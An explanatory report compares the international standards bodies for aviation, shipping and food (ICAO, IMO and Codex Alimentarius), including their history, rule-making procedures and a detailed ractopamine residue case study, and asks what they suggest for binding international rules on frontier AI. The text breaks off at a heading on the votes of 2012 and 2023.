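# Binding technical standards in aviation, shipping and food, and what they suggest for frontier AI

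## The three standards bodies and the rules that frontier AI has now

When an airliner lands in a foreign country, its airworthiness certificate, its pilots' licences and the runway markings all follow rules set by the International Civil Aviation Organization in Montreal. A cargo ship carries safety certificates under rules set by the International Maritime Organization in London. The Codex Alimentarius Commission in Rome has adopted upper limits for drug residues in beef. No common rule covers AI models offered across borders. A company in California can offer a model to users in Jakarta or Lagos on the day it is ready, and the model will have passed only the tests that the company chose or that the law in either place required.

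The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes the rules for aircraft, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) those for ships, and the Codex Alimentarius Commission those for food. Their members are governments, which do the voting. None of the three has inspectors who can ground an aircraft, hold a ship or destroy a container of meat, yet most countries apply their rules in great technical detail. People who want international rules for the most capable AI systems have therefore proposed the three bodies as models. The comparison's strength depends on which part of each regime one compares, because the bodies differ a good deal in who decides, what they produce and how binding it is.

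### ICAO, IMO and Codex

The Convention on International Civil Aviation, usually called the Chicago Convention, created ICAO. Fifty-two states signed it in December 1944. ICAO began work in April 1947 and later that year became a specialised agency of the United Nations, with its own treaty, members and budget. By July 2026 it had 193 member states, nearly every country in the world, according to ICAO's *International Civil Aviation Organization convenes extraordinary Assembly*. All of them sit in the Assembly, which normally meets every three years and elects a smaller Council to govern in between.

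The Council adopts the technical rules, called Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs), which ICAO publishes as Annexes to the Convention. States regard Standards as necessary for safe or regular air navigation, and Recommended Practices as only desirable. ICAO now manages more than 12,000 SARPs in 19 Annexes, covering subjects such as pilot licensing (Annex 1), aircraft airworthiness (Annex 8) and aerodrome design (Annex 14). The Air Navigation Commission prepares most SARPs. States nominate its members, who serve as independent experts rather than national delegates.

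The Council had 36 seats until June 2026 and now has 40. allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* reports that Ethiopia, Türkiye, Oman and Indonesia won the four new seats on 20 November 2026. About a fifth of the members still adopt rules for all of them.

IMO is also a specialised agency of the UN. Its founding treaty, the IMO Convention, came into force on 17 March 1958. IMO's *Member States, IGOs and NGOs* lists 176 member states and three associate members. It too has an Assembly and an elected Council, but its Maritime Safety Committee, not the Council, adopts the safety rules. Every member state has a seat on the committee. When the committee amends a treaty, it meets in an expanded form that includes countries that are party to the treaty but not members of IMO.

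The most important of these treaties is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, or SOLAS, whose current version dates from 1974. It sets minimum standards for how ships are built, equipped and operated. Much of the detail is in separate codes, such as those on life-saving appliances, dangerous goods and the safety management of shipping companies. A code binds states where SOLAS makes it mandatory, and is otherwise advice.

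A state's contribution to IMO's budget depends mainly on the tonnage of its merchant fleet, and ten seats on IMO's Council go to the states with the largest interest in providing shipping services. Because so many of the world's ships fly their flags, Liberia and Panama held two of those seats in 2024 and 2025, alongside China, Japan and the United States.

Two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), set up the Codex Alimentarius Commission between 1961 and 1963 through decisions of their governing bodies. Codex has no treaty of its own, and its founding instrument is the Statutes that the two agencies approved. Any member of either agency may join. The Commission's members are 188 countries and the European Union. The full membership adopts the standards, normally at a yearly session.

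The Codex Alimentarius (Latin for "food code") is a large collection of standards for particular foods, codes of hygienic practice, guidelines, and maximum levels for additives, contaminants and residues. For the shipment of beef, the most important texts are a code of hygiene for meat and the limits on veterinary drug residues in muscle, fat, liver and kidney. All of these texts are voluntary under Codex's own rules, but a country that ignores a Codex standard may get into trouble under trade law.

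| | ICAO | IMO | Codex Alimentarius Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding instrument | Chicago Convention, signed 1944 | IMO Convention, in force 1958 | Statutes from FAO and WHO, 1961–1963 |
| Parent organisation | United Nations (specialised agency) | United Nations (specialised agency) | FAO and WHO jointly |
| Members | 193 states | 176 states, 3 associate members | 188 states and the European Union |
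| Who adopts the technical rules | Council of 40 states | Maritime Safety Committee, open to all members | The Commission, open to all members |
| Main product | SARPs in 19 Annexes | SOLAS and its codes | Food standards, guidelines and residue limits |
| Force on paper | States apply a Standard or notify a difference | Binding on parties to the treaty | Voluntary |

### Who writes a rule, whom it binds and who enforces it

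People use "treaty", "standard" and "guideline" loosely, which causes confusion when they say that AI needs "an ICAO". A treaty is an agreement between states that binds those that consent to it, usually through ratification, a formal act that often follows a vote in the national parliament. A technical standard is a detailed rule that a body adopts under a treaty or its own statutes, and it can be changed without every state's ratification. A guideline is non-binding advice.

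ICAO can adopt a technical standard much faster than it can amend its treaty. A new standard or recommended practice (SARP) typically takes about two years from first proposal to adoption. Enlarging the ICAO Council from 36 seats to 40, by contrast, required an amendment to the Chicago Convention. States signed the amendment in October 2016, but it needed 128 ratifications, and the last of these came from Ecuador almost ten years later, on 12 June 2026 (ICAO 2026). If states had to ratify each technical rule, the rules could hardly keep pace with aircraft design, let alone AI.

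Lawyers dispute whether ICAO's Standards are binding. Albisinni (2022) calls them highly effective "considering they are not formally binding". Article 37 of the Convention gives this view some support, because it commits each state only to collaborate in securing "the highest practicable degree of uniformity". A state that cannot or will not apply a Standard may also formally notify ICAO of a "difference" between its own rules and the Standard. But a rule that a state must either follow or openly depart from is much more than advice. Here, a binding technical standard means a detailed technical rule that a state is legally obliged, or under strong legal pressure, to apply. ICAO's Standards and IMO's mandatory codes meet this definition directly, while Codex standards meet it only with the help of trade law.

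All of these rules are addressed to states. Airlines are not parties to the Chicago Convention, nor are shipowners parties to SOLAS. A Standard on cockpit voice recorders applies to an airline because the state that licenses the airline has put the requirement into its own law, and any fine for breaking it is imposed under that law. Article 87 of the Convention comes closest to binding a company directly. It covers an airline that defies a final ruling in a dispute between states, but the duty falls on the member states, each of which undertakes to keep the airline out of its airspace. The distinction between duties on states and duties on companies is easy to lose in AI because much of the discussion concerns promises by companies. A company's promise to a government creates no duty for any state, and usually no legal duty for the company either.

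Some rules apply to a product, such as those on the strength of a wing, the number of lifeboats or the micrograms of a drug in a kilogram of liver. Others apply to the authority that approves the product, and require a country to have the laws, inspectors, licences and sanctions to supervise an industry. In aviation, this system is usually called safety oversight. Shipping needs both kinds of rule because a port official can count lifeboats but cannot re-examine the ship's engineer, and has to trust a certificate that is only as good as the authority that issued it. Under amendments to IMO's convention on the training of seafarers, in force since February 1997, governments submit details of how they train, examine and certify crews, and, according to IMO's *Conventions*, the Maritime Safety Committee judges whether the country meets the requirements. Some proposals for AI would adopt a similar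 approach, called jurisdictional certification, in which an international body would certify a country's regulatory system and leave individual companies and models to that country.

Finally, the body that writes a rule almost never enforces it. IMO states that it "has no powers to enforce conventions", and ICAO calls the interpretation and implementation of its standards "a sovereign regulatory responsibility of state authorities". Suppose a ship registered in Liberia arrives in Rotterdam with fire pumps that plainly do not match its safety certificate. IMO's members wrote the rule about the pumps. Liberia is the flag state, the country where the ship is registered and whose law governs it, and it is responsible for the certificate even if a private firm inspected the ship on its behalf. Dutch officials can hold the ship because SOLAS allows the port state to inspect a foreign ship and keep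 it in port when there are "clear grounds" to doubt its certificate. For food, the importing country checks beef at its border under its own law, and Codex has no part in the decision.

### What counts as frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models, those able to pose risks to public safety. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and plan a series of actions, unlike one that only reads X-rays or sets insurance premiums. The risks include models helping with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and people losing control of a system.

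The definition moves with the technology, and a legislator cannot just write "most capable" into a statute. The usual substitute is the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, and a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 both used 10^26. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, compared these thresholds with those in proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals generally set lower ones, from 10^21 to 10^25. The highest of these figures is 100,000 times the lowest, so people who agree that frontier AI needs rules can have very different sets of models in mind.

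Computation is useful as a yardstick because it can be measured and tends to rise with a model's abilities. But that tendency is an observed pattern and isn't guaranteed to hold. Better algorithms need less computation for the same result, so any fixed threshold goes out of date. There is also no agreement on whether to count the computation that a model uses after its main training. One proposal in the comparison would have states review the threshold at least once a year, and another would revise it every couple of months.

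Testing what a model can do would be more direct than using a threshold in FLOP, which only picks out the models that someone ought to examine. But a test can reveal a danger without establishing that a model is safe. Engineers trust the tests behind an airworthiness certificate, whereas the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, accepted in 2024 that its evaluations could not serve as certification. This limitation matters more now because models have become far more capable since then.

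### The rules in late 2026

The European Union has the most developed law for these models, the AI Act of 2024. Unlike an ICAO Standard, it binds companies directly, including foreign ones that sell in the EU. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

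The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, order providers to restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't set a technical standard that a model must pass. The detail is in a code of practice from July 2025. Companies may sign the code or show compliance in some other way.

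In the United States, the statutory duties come from state laws. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and developers must report serious incidents to a state office. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Federal arrangements are voluntary. Developers let a centre in the Commerce Department test some models, and in September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord that courts cannot enforce. China has binding rules for generative AI services offered to its public.

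International rules for frontier AI are much less developed. Scholefield and colleagues listed the main efforts up to early 2025, including the OECD's AI principles, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, and judged that many of them rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. The Council of Europe's convention is a treaty, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and contains no technical specification for frontier models. The International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards bodies, has published a detailed standard for managing AI inside a company, ISO/IEC 42001, but no state has to apply it. No international rule yet tells governments which tests a frontier model must pass before a company in their territory may release it.

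## Why states created the three bodies

States generally accepted common safety rules for shipping only after disasters such as the sinking of the Titanic. In aviation and food, governments acted mainly to remove obstacles to industries that were already growing across borders. Governments also had to set aside disputes over markets before permanent bodies for shipping and aviation could start work.

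### Shipping

States had been making treaties on safety at sea since the mid-nineteenth century, according to IMO's history, but they would not accept a permanent body. A conference in Washington in 1889 discussed creating one but declared it "not considered expedient" for the present, without giving a reason. Telegraphs, weather reporting and the post already had international organisations by then. IMO's *Convention on the International Maritime Organization* attributes the refusal to the shipping industry's distrust of any attempt to control it or restrict its commercial freedom.

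More than 800 passengers and 688 crew died when the Titanic sank in April 1912, according to HM Coastguard's *How the loss of RMS Titanic changed safety at sea*. Delegates from 13 countries met in London in November 1913 and signed the first SOLAS treaty on 20 January 1914. Lord Mersey, who had run the British inquiry into the disaster, led the British delegation. The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)* lists the main provisions: lifeboats and lifejackets for everyone on board, a radiotelegraph on each ship, emergency drills, inspections during and after construction, yearly certificates, and an international patrol to warn ships of ice.

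The treaty was due to take effect on 1 July 1915 but never did. Only Britain, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden ratified it. *The International Conference on Safety of Life at Sea, 1914* (Phillips and Sirkar, 2012) explains that the United States and many others suspended ratification when the First World War began. Even Britain, which ratified in December 1914, reserved the right to delay enforcing some provisions until the fighting ended.

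Some of the rules reached ships anyway, through national law. Britain passed a Merchant Shipping Act in 1914 to back up the treaty, and Ships & Ports' *The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* says the 1914 text led to extensive regulations in Britain, France, the United States and Scandinavia. Shipowners in those countries therefore had new duties but could not be sure that foreign competitors had the same ones.

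Eighteen countries negotiated a second SOLAS treaty in London in 1929. It kept the first treaty's basic fire safety requirements and came into force in 1933, 21 years after the Titanic sank. A third version followed in 1948 and a fourth in 1960, mainly because the existing texts had become outdated. Technical developments had overtaken the 1929 treaty by 1948, and the 1948 treaty needed revision by the mid-1950s. IMO's *History of life-saving appliances requirements* records that the 1960 version extended many passenger-ship rules to cargo ships. That version took almost five years to come into force, and amending it was so slow that states wrote a new treaty in 1974 with a faster amendment procedure.

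For more than thirty years, states made and replaced shipping rules by calling a conference, usually in London. The permanent body, IMO, was one of many new organisations formed around the United Nations. A conference in Geneva adopted its founding convention on 6 March 1948, but the convention took ten years to come into force. It needed 21 states to join, including seven with fleets of at least a million gross tons, so the large shipping countries could delay it by staying out.

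The convention's economic clauses caused most of the trouble. Its first article mentioned maritime safety briefly, at the end of a paragraph, and focused on ending discrimination and "unnecessary restrictions" by governments. It also let the organisation consider unfair practices by shipping companies. Some governments feared interference with their national shipping industries and laws. Others thought that the handful of countries dominating the trade had written the convention for their own benefit. Meanwhile, technical work went on before IMO existed. In 1954 a conference in London adopted a treaty on oil pollution and assigned it to the future organisation.

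Governments avoided the economic clauses by attaching reservations, formal statements that limit what a state accepts when it joins a treaty. Several said, in identical wording, that IMO could contribute in "technical and nautical matters" and that they might consider withdrawing if it moved into purely commercial ones. Egypt and Japan joined in March 1958, bringing the number of parties to 21. By the time IMO first met, in January 1959, states had attached so many reservations that it had to confine itself mainly to technical work. The Nautical Institute's *The IMO* attributes the organisation's present lack of a commercial remit to the same reservations.

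Even on technical matters, states gave the new body little power. Its functions were at first "consultative and advisory", and it could draft treaties and call conferences but could not adopt a treaty itself. Its Maritime Safety Committee had 14 elected members, eight of them from the largest shipowning nations, and did not open to all members until an amendment took effect in 1978. The committee can now also amend treaties, so today's IMO is a poor guide to what states were willing to create in 1948.

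### Aviation

States tried binding technical rules for aircraft soon after the First World War. The annexes to the Paris Convention of 1919 covered airworthiness certificates, pilots' qualifications, signals and other technical subjects, and had the same legal force as the treaty. No air disaster prompted the convention. Its weakness was that some countries stayed out, most importantly the United States, which signed but never ratified it. The annexes could not give airlines common rules in those countries.

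By 1944 the Second World War had produced long-range aircraft, many new airfields and radar. The newsletter Regroup Playbook reports that fragmented prewar agreements still governed international flights, and that more than fifty delegations came to Chicago late that year because governments feared that a lack of common technical standards and transit rights would hold back peacetime flying.

The Americans and the British disagreed about who should profit from international aviation. The United States had a large lead in aircraft production and argued for "freedom in the air", roughly today's open skies, with airlines free to compete for international routes. Britain wanted "order in the air", with an international authority allocating routes and regulating fares, because Churchill's government feared that the American fleet would otherwise monopolise world aviation.

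The conference never really settled this, leaving market access and landing rights to deals between pairs of countries. The convention requires a scheduled airline to get permission from each state it flies into or over. But while the two delegations argued, subcommittees agreed on shared standards for weather reporting, air traffic control and pilot licensing. "Gentlemen, everybody is against bad weather," Fiorello La Guardia, the mayor of New York and a US delegate, told reporters.

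La Guardia's joke is also a fair account of why the technical work succeeded. A common format for weather reports is useful to airlines of any size and doesn't take routes from anyone. The convention added a commercial reward for meeting the standards. States must recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as the international minimum. Without such a rule, an airline might have to satisfy a different authority in each country it flew to.

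Regroup Playbook argues for an "ICAO for AI". It draws the lesson from Chicago that states should settle safety together and leave competition to smaller deals, which suits its argument. The convention's text reflects that division, but it can't show that the technical talks would have failed if they had been combined with the economic ones. IMO's history is better evidence on that point, because its drafters combined the two and lost ten years. The Chicago Convention came into force in April 1947, 28 months after it was signed.

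### Food

Adulterated food led many European countries to pass general food laws in the second half of the nineteenth century. Enforcing these laws required deciding what counted as impure. After Austria's law took effect in 1897, analysts and experts differed in their findings on food samples, and producers and traders demanded a common code. In 1907 the Interior Ministry appointed a commission, which worked from draft chapters that scientists had written on their own initiative in the 1890s. The commission published three volumes between 1911 and 1917 as the *Codex Alimentarius Austriacus*. The code was not binding law, but courts used it to decide what a product had to be.

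The same problem existed between countries. Each had its own definitions and limits, so a food that was lawful at home could be unlawful at its destination. *Codex Alimentarius*, a short history by Randell, then an FAO official, traces the pressure for common standards to trade associations of the early twentieth century, such as the International Dairy Federation, founded in 1903. In 1943 President Roosevelt convened the conference that led to FAO, where delegates recognised that differing standards would hamper both trade and the feeding of poorly nourished regions. In 1950 an expert committee of FAO and WHO called national food rules "often conflicting and contradictory".

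Safety was also a motive. FAO's *Origins of the Codex Alimentarius* describes growing public fear of hazards that nobody could see, smell or taste, such as additives and pesticide residues. This fear built up over years, not from any one event. The experts who examined additives in 1955 worried about insufficient control, but also that different controls in each country would create an "undesirable deterrent to international trade".

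A European food code nearly came before the global one. Hans Frenzel, who chaired the Austrian code from 1951, persuaded other governments and scientists to plan a *Codex Alimentarius Europaeus*, and a council for it first met in Vienna in June 1958. Between 18 and 21 countries took part in its meetings. Vojir, Schübl and Elmadfa (2012), in *The Origins of a Global Standard for Food Quality and Safety*, write that the council made good progress, whereas Randell writes that it was short of money and never resolved many disputes over individual standards. Neither account is quite disinterested, since Randell worked for FAO and two of the other three worked at the Austrian codex office. The council itself asked to be associated with WHO in August 1960, and WHO passed the request to FAO.

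Argentina was promoting a Latin American code at the same time. Rules that removed trade barriers within Europe or Latin America could create new ones between the two regions, and Vojir and colleagues say that FAO and WHO wanted to head off the regional codes for this reason. In October 1960 a conference of FAO's European members endorsed international agreement on minimum food standards to protect health, ensure quality and reduce trade barriers.

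FAO's governing conference created the Codex Alimentarius Commission in November 1961. Its *Résolution N°12/61 Codex Alimentarius* (1961) gives the reasons as protecting consumers and producers, reducing trade barriers, and stopping organisations from wasting money and effort on overlapping standards. A joint FAO/WHO conference in Geneva planned the work in October 1962, and WHO's assembly gave its approval in May 1963. FAO needed WHO because much of the subject was health and some eastern European countries belonged only to WHO.

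The Codex Alimentarius Commission first met in Rome from 25 June to 3 July 1963, according to its *Participants and Officers of the Commission* (1963). Representatives of 30 countries attended, and an American chaired. The Commission started with texts that others had finished before it existed. Its *First Reading of Completed Draft Standards* (1963) lists these texts, including 18 on fresh fruit and vegetables from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe. Governments had until the end of February 1964 to comment, so the Commission could not have adopted even these before its second session that autumn.

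Austria and France, whose experts had done much to prepare a European code, joined only in 1965. They waited until the Commission gave its European group more autonomy and FAO and WHO agreed to pay its costs from their general budgets. Although Codex standards were voluntary, these governments bargained over control and money before taking part.

### Whether states need a disaster

| | Shipping | Aviation | Food |
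|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Sinking of the Titanic, 1912 | Wartime growth of long-range flying, and the approach of peace, 1944 | Conflicting national laws, and rival regional codes by 1960 |
| Commercial interest | Owners resisted control, but common rules put similar costs on foreign rivals | Airlines needed certificates and procedures that worked abroad | Traders wanted one set of requirements |
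| Role of the leading power | Britain led the first SOLAS talks and hosted the next two conferences | The United States pressed for expansion and lost the argument for open competition | No single state led; FAO took over a European project |
| From trigger to working rules | 21 years, to the 1929 treaty's entry into force | 28 months, to the Chicago Convention's entry into force | At least four years, from the 1960 conference to the second session |

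The times in the last row depend heavily on the starting date. Aviation took 28 years counting from the Paris Convention, and food took about sixty counting from the founding of the dairy federation. Shipping, the only case that began with a disaster, was not quick by any count. Governments signed a text less than two years after the Titanic sank, but it did not enter into force, and a permanent organisation came decades later for other reasons.

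The Second World War helped bring about all three bodies, because governments were building international organisations at the time and could add one more. Randell writes that the devastation of Europe convinced politicians that they needed more agricultural trade, and IMO says that hopes for a permanent shipping body came to nothing until the United Nations existed. Someone who thinks disasters are necessary could reasonably point to the war, but it was not a failure of aircraft, ships or food. The three cases are also less independent than they look, since the same few years after 1943 produced ICAO, the IMO convention and the two parent organisations of Codex.

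The food case instead suggests a slower route, in which harm matters earlier. Adulteration led to national laws, the laws differed, the differences obstructed trade, and traders then asked for common standards. AI may already be partway along this route, since the European Union, China and several American states now have different rules for it. A serious accident could speed up agreement, as one did at the London shipping conference of 1913, but it could also produce a hurried treaty that the main powers don't ratify.

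### Conditions to check for AI

Three successes are a small and biased sample. Comparing them with earlier failures helps, because the 1889 proposal, the Paris Convention and the European food code each lacked something that a later effort had. Four conditions seem to have mattered, and we can look for each of them in AI.

1. Important firms lose money when national rules differ, or when rules bind them and not their foreign rivals. For AI, the evidence would be rising compliance costs and companies asking for one international rule. Regroup Playbook cites an International Chamber of Commerce report that a patchwork of national AI standards is already raising the cost of business. The cost is probably still small next to that of a food shipment stuck at a border, because a developer can offer a model in most countries without anyone's approval.

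2. Experts already agree on much of the content. Delegates in 1914 knew that a ship needed a lifeboat place for each person, and the first Codex session had finished drafts before it. The check for AI is whether laboratories in different countries could test the same model and reach the same verdict on its safety. At present they probably couldn't, and AI is closer to Austrian food control in 1897, when analysts disagreed about samples and the code did not yet exist.

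3. Governments can write the safety rules without deciding who wins the market. Chicago's delegates did this by leaving routes to bilateral deals, and IMO's members did it by reservation. Codex did it less cleanly, since a definition of cheese can shut out a producer, but it left tariffs and quotas alone. For AI, rules on testing or incident reporting could pass this check. A limit on the computation used in training would have more trouble, because it would also decide who may build the strongest model.

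4. The states with the largest industries join, on terms that they can live with. The 1914 SOLAS treaty had five ratifications, and the Paris Convention lacked the United States. IMO's convention could not start without seven large fleets, and those governments joined once they had limited what the organisation could do. For frontier AI the states that matter most are the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, and the thing to look for is a formal legal commitment by both.

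## How a technical standard is written and agreed

A technical standard follows a similar path in all three bodies. Someone proposes it, specialists draft it, governments comment on it, and a body of governments adopts it. The three differ most in how far they separate specialists from governments. Codex separates them most clearly, at least for chemicals in food, but a long dispute over the livestock drug ractopamine put that separation under heavy strain.

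### From proposal to adoption

The idea for an aviation rule may come from an accident investigation, a state, a regional body or industry. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, ICAO's staff, its Air Navigation Commission and its Council review each idea before it enters the work programme. Specialists, generally from governments and industry, then develop a recommendation. The Commission reviews it, sends it to states and industry for comment, and adjusts it after reading the replies. The Council then receives the proposal with an assessment of its effects and a plan for putting it into practice. Adoption requires the votes of two-thirds of the Council.

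The Air Navigation Commission does most of the screening of proposed standards. Its 19 members typically meet for three nine-week sessions a year and, according to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission*, are responsible for 17 of the 19 Annexes. They serve as independent experts, but the nominations favour countries with large aviation industries. In October 2026 the members included nominees of the United States, France, Canada and Brazil, while African countries had two nominees between them.

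At IMO, a member state that wants a new rule submits a paper to the Maritime Safety Committee explaining why the rule is needed and what it would cost the industry. If the committee agrees, it passes the work to one of seven subcommittees, such as the one on ship systems and equipment, which deals with lifeboats and fire protection. Delegates do much of the drafting by correspondence between meetings and in small groups during them. The text then returns to the committee, which approves it, circulates it for at least six months and then adopts it. An amendment to SOLAS needs a two-thirds majority of the treaty's parties present and voting. IMO has no counterpart to ICAO's independent commissioners, so an official who helped draft a rule in a subcommittee may well vote on it later.

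Codex has eight steps, which FAO and WHO's *Codex Alimentarius Commission Procedural Manual* (2023) describes in detail:

1. The Commission decides to write a standard and chooses a committee for the work, after its smaller Executive Committee has reviewed the proposal.
2. The Secretariat arranges a first draft.
3. Governments and interested international organisations comment, including on the effects on their economic interests.
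4. The committee considers the comments and may amend the text.
5. The Commission adopts the text as a draft standard.
6. Governments and organisations comment again.
7. The committee considers the new comments and may amend the text again.
8. The Commission adopts the text as a Codex standard.

The Codex Alimentarius Commission can skip Steps 6 and 7 by a two-thirds vote, or hold a disputed text at Step 8. It must try to reach consensus and may vote only if that fails. The Commission has revised its manual, but its *About Codex texts* still describes eight steps and two rounds of comment.

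### Scientists and governments in Codex

For chemicals in food, Codex gives scientists and governments separate jobs. Scientists estimate how much of a substance people can safely consume (risk assessment), and governments decide whether to adopt a limit (part of risk management).

FAO and WHO convene two expert committees for the scientific work. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) covers additives, contaminants and veterinary drugs, and the Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR) covers pesticides. Their members serve as individual scientists rather than as delegates. The groups can be very small. Five people conducted JECFA's 2010 review of ractopamine: a London professor, two French laboratory scientists, and consultants from Germany and the United States.

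For veterinary drugs, JECFA uses toxicology to work out a safe daily intake, then recommends residue limits that keep people within it. For pesticides, JMPR starts with the residues left in field trials at the highest dose that national authorities allow farmers to use, then checks that people who eat the crop would stay within a safe intake. A pesticide limit is therefore more a check on how farmers use the pesticide than a line between safe and unsafe food, and a crop slightly above the limit is not necessarily dangerous.

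Codex can't completely separate the two jobs. Its principles allow governments to consider legitimate factors other than the science, as long as these concern consumers' health or fair trade. If members agree on the level of health protection but disagree about something else, those that object may decline to accept the standard without blocking it. This works well when a handful of countries object, but much less well when nearly half do.

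### What industry contributes

Governments need companies' knowledge to write these rules, because companies build the aircraft, run the ships and develop the drugs. All three bodies let industry take part openly. At ICAO, people from industry and the professions sit in the expert groups and observe the Air Navigation Commission. In *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels*, the air traffic controllers' federation, IFATCA, claims a key role in the process. At IMO, associations of shipowners and of classification societies (the private bodies that survey ships) can submit papers and speak but cannot vote.

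Codex goes further for milk and cheese by taking its starting text from an industry association. At Step 2 the Secretariat circulates the recommendations of the International Dairy Federation. Leprêtre (2025) reports that New Zealand and the United States offered in 2025 to help prepare a paper on whether this arrangement was still relevant.

Companies can also influence national delegations, because each government chooses its own. The US agriculture department listed seven advisers from outside government in the 24-member American delegation to the 2021 Codex session (USDA, 2021). The practice is more troubling in shipping, where private companies in Virginia run the ship registries of Liberia and the Marshall Islands, and their staff have sat in those countries' delegations to IMO. A registry earns its fees from shipowners, so its commercial interests may affect what a delegate says on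 the country's behalf.

Industry's control over the evidence is probably more important than its participation in setting standards, which doesn't prove that it gets the rules it wants. FAO (2010) acknowledges that most of the evaluations in its JECFA volume rest on unpublished proprietary data, which outside scientists can't easily check. For ractopamine, many of the key reports came from the manufacturer, Elanco, then a division of the drug company Eli Lilly.

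Experts' connections have also caused disputes. In 2016 JMPR concluded that the weedkiller glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer through diet. Campaigners objected that the meeting's chairman was also a vice-president of the European branch of a research institute that took money from pesticide makers. He replied that the post was unpaid and that he held it as a public-sector scientist.

Defenders can say that manufacturers ought to pay for testing their own products, and that the committees do turn them down. JECFA first considered ractopamine in 1992 and declined to set a safe intake because the data had gaps. Elanco had to produce more studies, and the limits JECFA eventually recommended were stricter than the American ones. This is a fair answer to the charge that industry dictates the result, but it doesn't answer the complaint about secrecy, and companies still decide which studies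 are done.

### Ractopamine, from dose to limit

Farmers add ractopamine to the feed of pigs and cattle before slaughter to produce more lean meat. The drug acts on some of the same receptors as adrenaline, so the main concern for people who eat the meat is its effect on the heart.

*Ractopamine (addendum)*, first drafted by Ungemach for JECFA's 2004 evaluation, describes the decisive experiment, in which six healthy men took single doses of 67, 133, 200, 333 and 597 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, 48 hours apart. At 200 micrograms and above, some of them occasionally felt their hearts race or pound. At 133, the researchers measured only minor effects on the heart and circulation. At 67, they found none that JECFA considered relevant. JECFA therefore took 67 micrograms, the lowest dose tested, as the no-observed-effect level, which is the highest dose at which investigators see no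 relevant effect.

JECFA then divided by a safety factor. It used 10 because people vary, and a further 5 to protect sensitive individuals and to allow for such a small study:

67 ÷ (10 × 5) = 1.34, which JECFA rounded to 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight per day.

This figure is the acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk. For someone weighing 60 kilograms, it is 60 micrograms a day.

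The last stage turns a limit on what people eat into a limit on what meat contains. JECFA assumed that a person eats a generous portion of each kind of tissue every day, and checked the total against the acceptable intake.

| Tissue | Recommended limit (micrograms per kg) | Assumed daily portion | Ractopamine eaten at the limit (micrograms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle | 10 | 300 g | 3 |
| Liver | 40 | 100 g | 4 |
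| Kidney | 90 | 50 g | 4.5 |
| Fat | 10 | 50 g | 0.5 |

The last column adds up to 12 micrograms, well below the acceptable intake of 60. But the limits cover only ractopamine itself, and animals convert much of the drug into other substances. When JECFA included these, its estimate rose to 50 micrograms, or 84 per cent of the acceptable intake. That estimate was a deliberate worst case, and when JECFA used typical residues in pig tissue, it estimated an intake of 9 micrograms a day.

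The calculation depended on several choices by the experts. Dogs were far more sensitive than people seemed to be. They showed no significant effect at 2 micrograms per kilogram but clear effects at the next dose, 50. JECFA decided that monkeys, which tolerated 125, were a better guide to the human heart. Dividing the dogs' 2 micrograms by 100, the customary factor for animal studies, would have given a safe intake of 0.02 micrograms, a fiftieth of what JECFA chose. Dividing the monkeys' 125 by 100 gives 1.25, which is the American acceptable intake in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Ractopamine* (2019). The American limits for muscle are 30 micrograms per kilogram in cattle and 50 in pigs, three and five times the Codex figure.

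### What the science settled

JECFA and its European critics disagreed about the drug's effects on the heart. Both thought it was unlikely to cause cancer in consumers. JECFA estimated that the doses linked to benign tumours in mice and rats were at least 20,000 times the acceptable intake.

The European Commission had asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific agency for food, to review JECFA's work. In 2009 EFSA concluded that the study of six men could not support any acceptable daily intake. It noted that the study was originally designed as preliminary and open-label, so the participants knew what they were taking (copy of the opinion posted by the Taiwanese group EAST, 2012). JECFA also knew the study was small, and had added its factor of 5 partly for that reason. Whether a larger margin can make up for a weak study is a matter of judgement, and the two groups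 of qualified scientists disagreed.

China's delegates also pointed out that many people in Asia eat lung, stomach, heart and intestines, for which JECFA had recommended no limits. China submitted three new studies of pigs. In one, from Wuhan, residues were higher in the lungs than in the liver or kidneys, and were still detectable there nine days after the last dose. Twelve hours after the drug was withdrawn, the kidneys contained between 178 and 374 micrograms per kilogram, two to four times the proposed limit, though most were below it by 24 hours. JECFA reviewed the studies and left its existing limits unchanged. According to a library summary of FAO (2010), it found them compatible with the acceptable intake.

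Other objections had little to do with residues. The EU had banned growth promoters since 1996, including in imported meat, and EFSA also looked at whether the drug was safe for the animals. Residue measurements can't settle whether farmers should use drugs to make healthy animals leaner, and Codex didn't claim to settle that. It sets limits for residues and leaves the authorisation of the drugs to others (UN News, 2012).

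### The votes of 2012 and 2023

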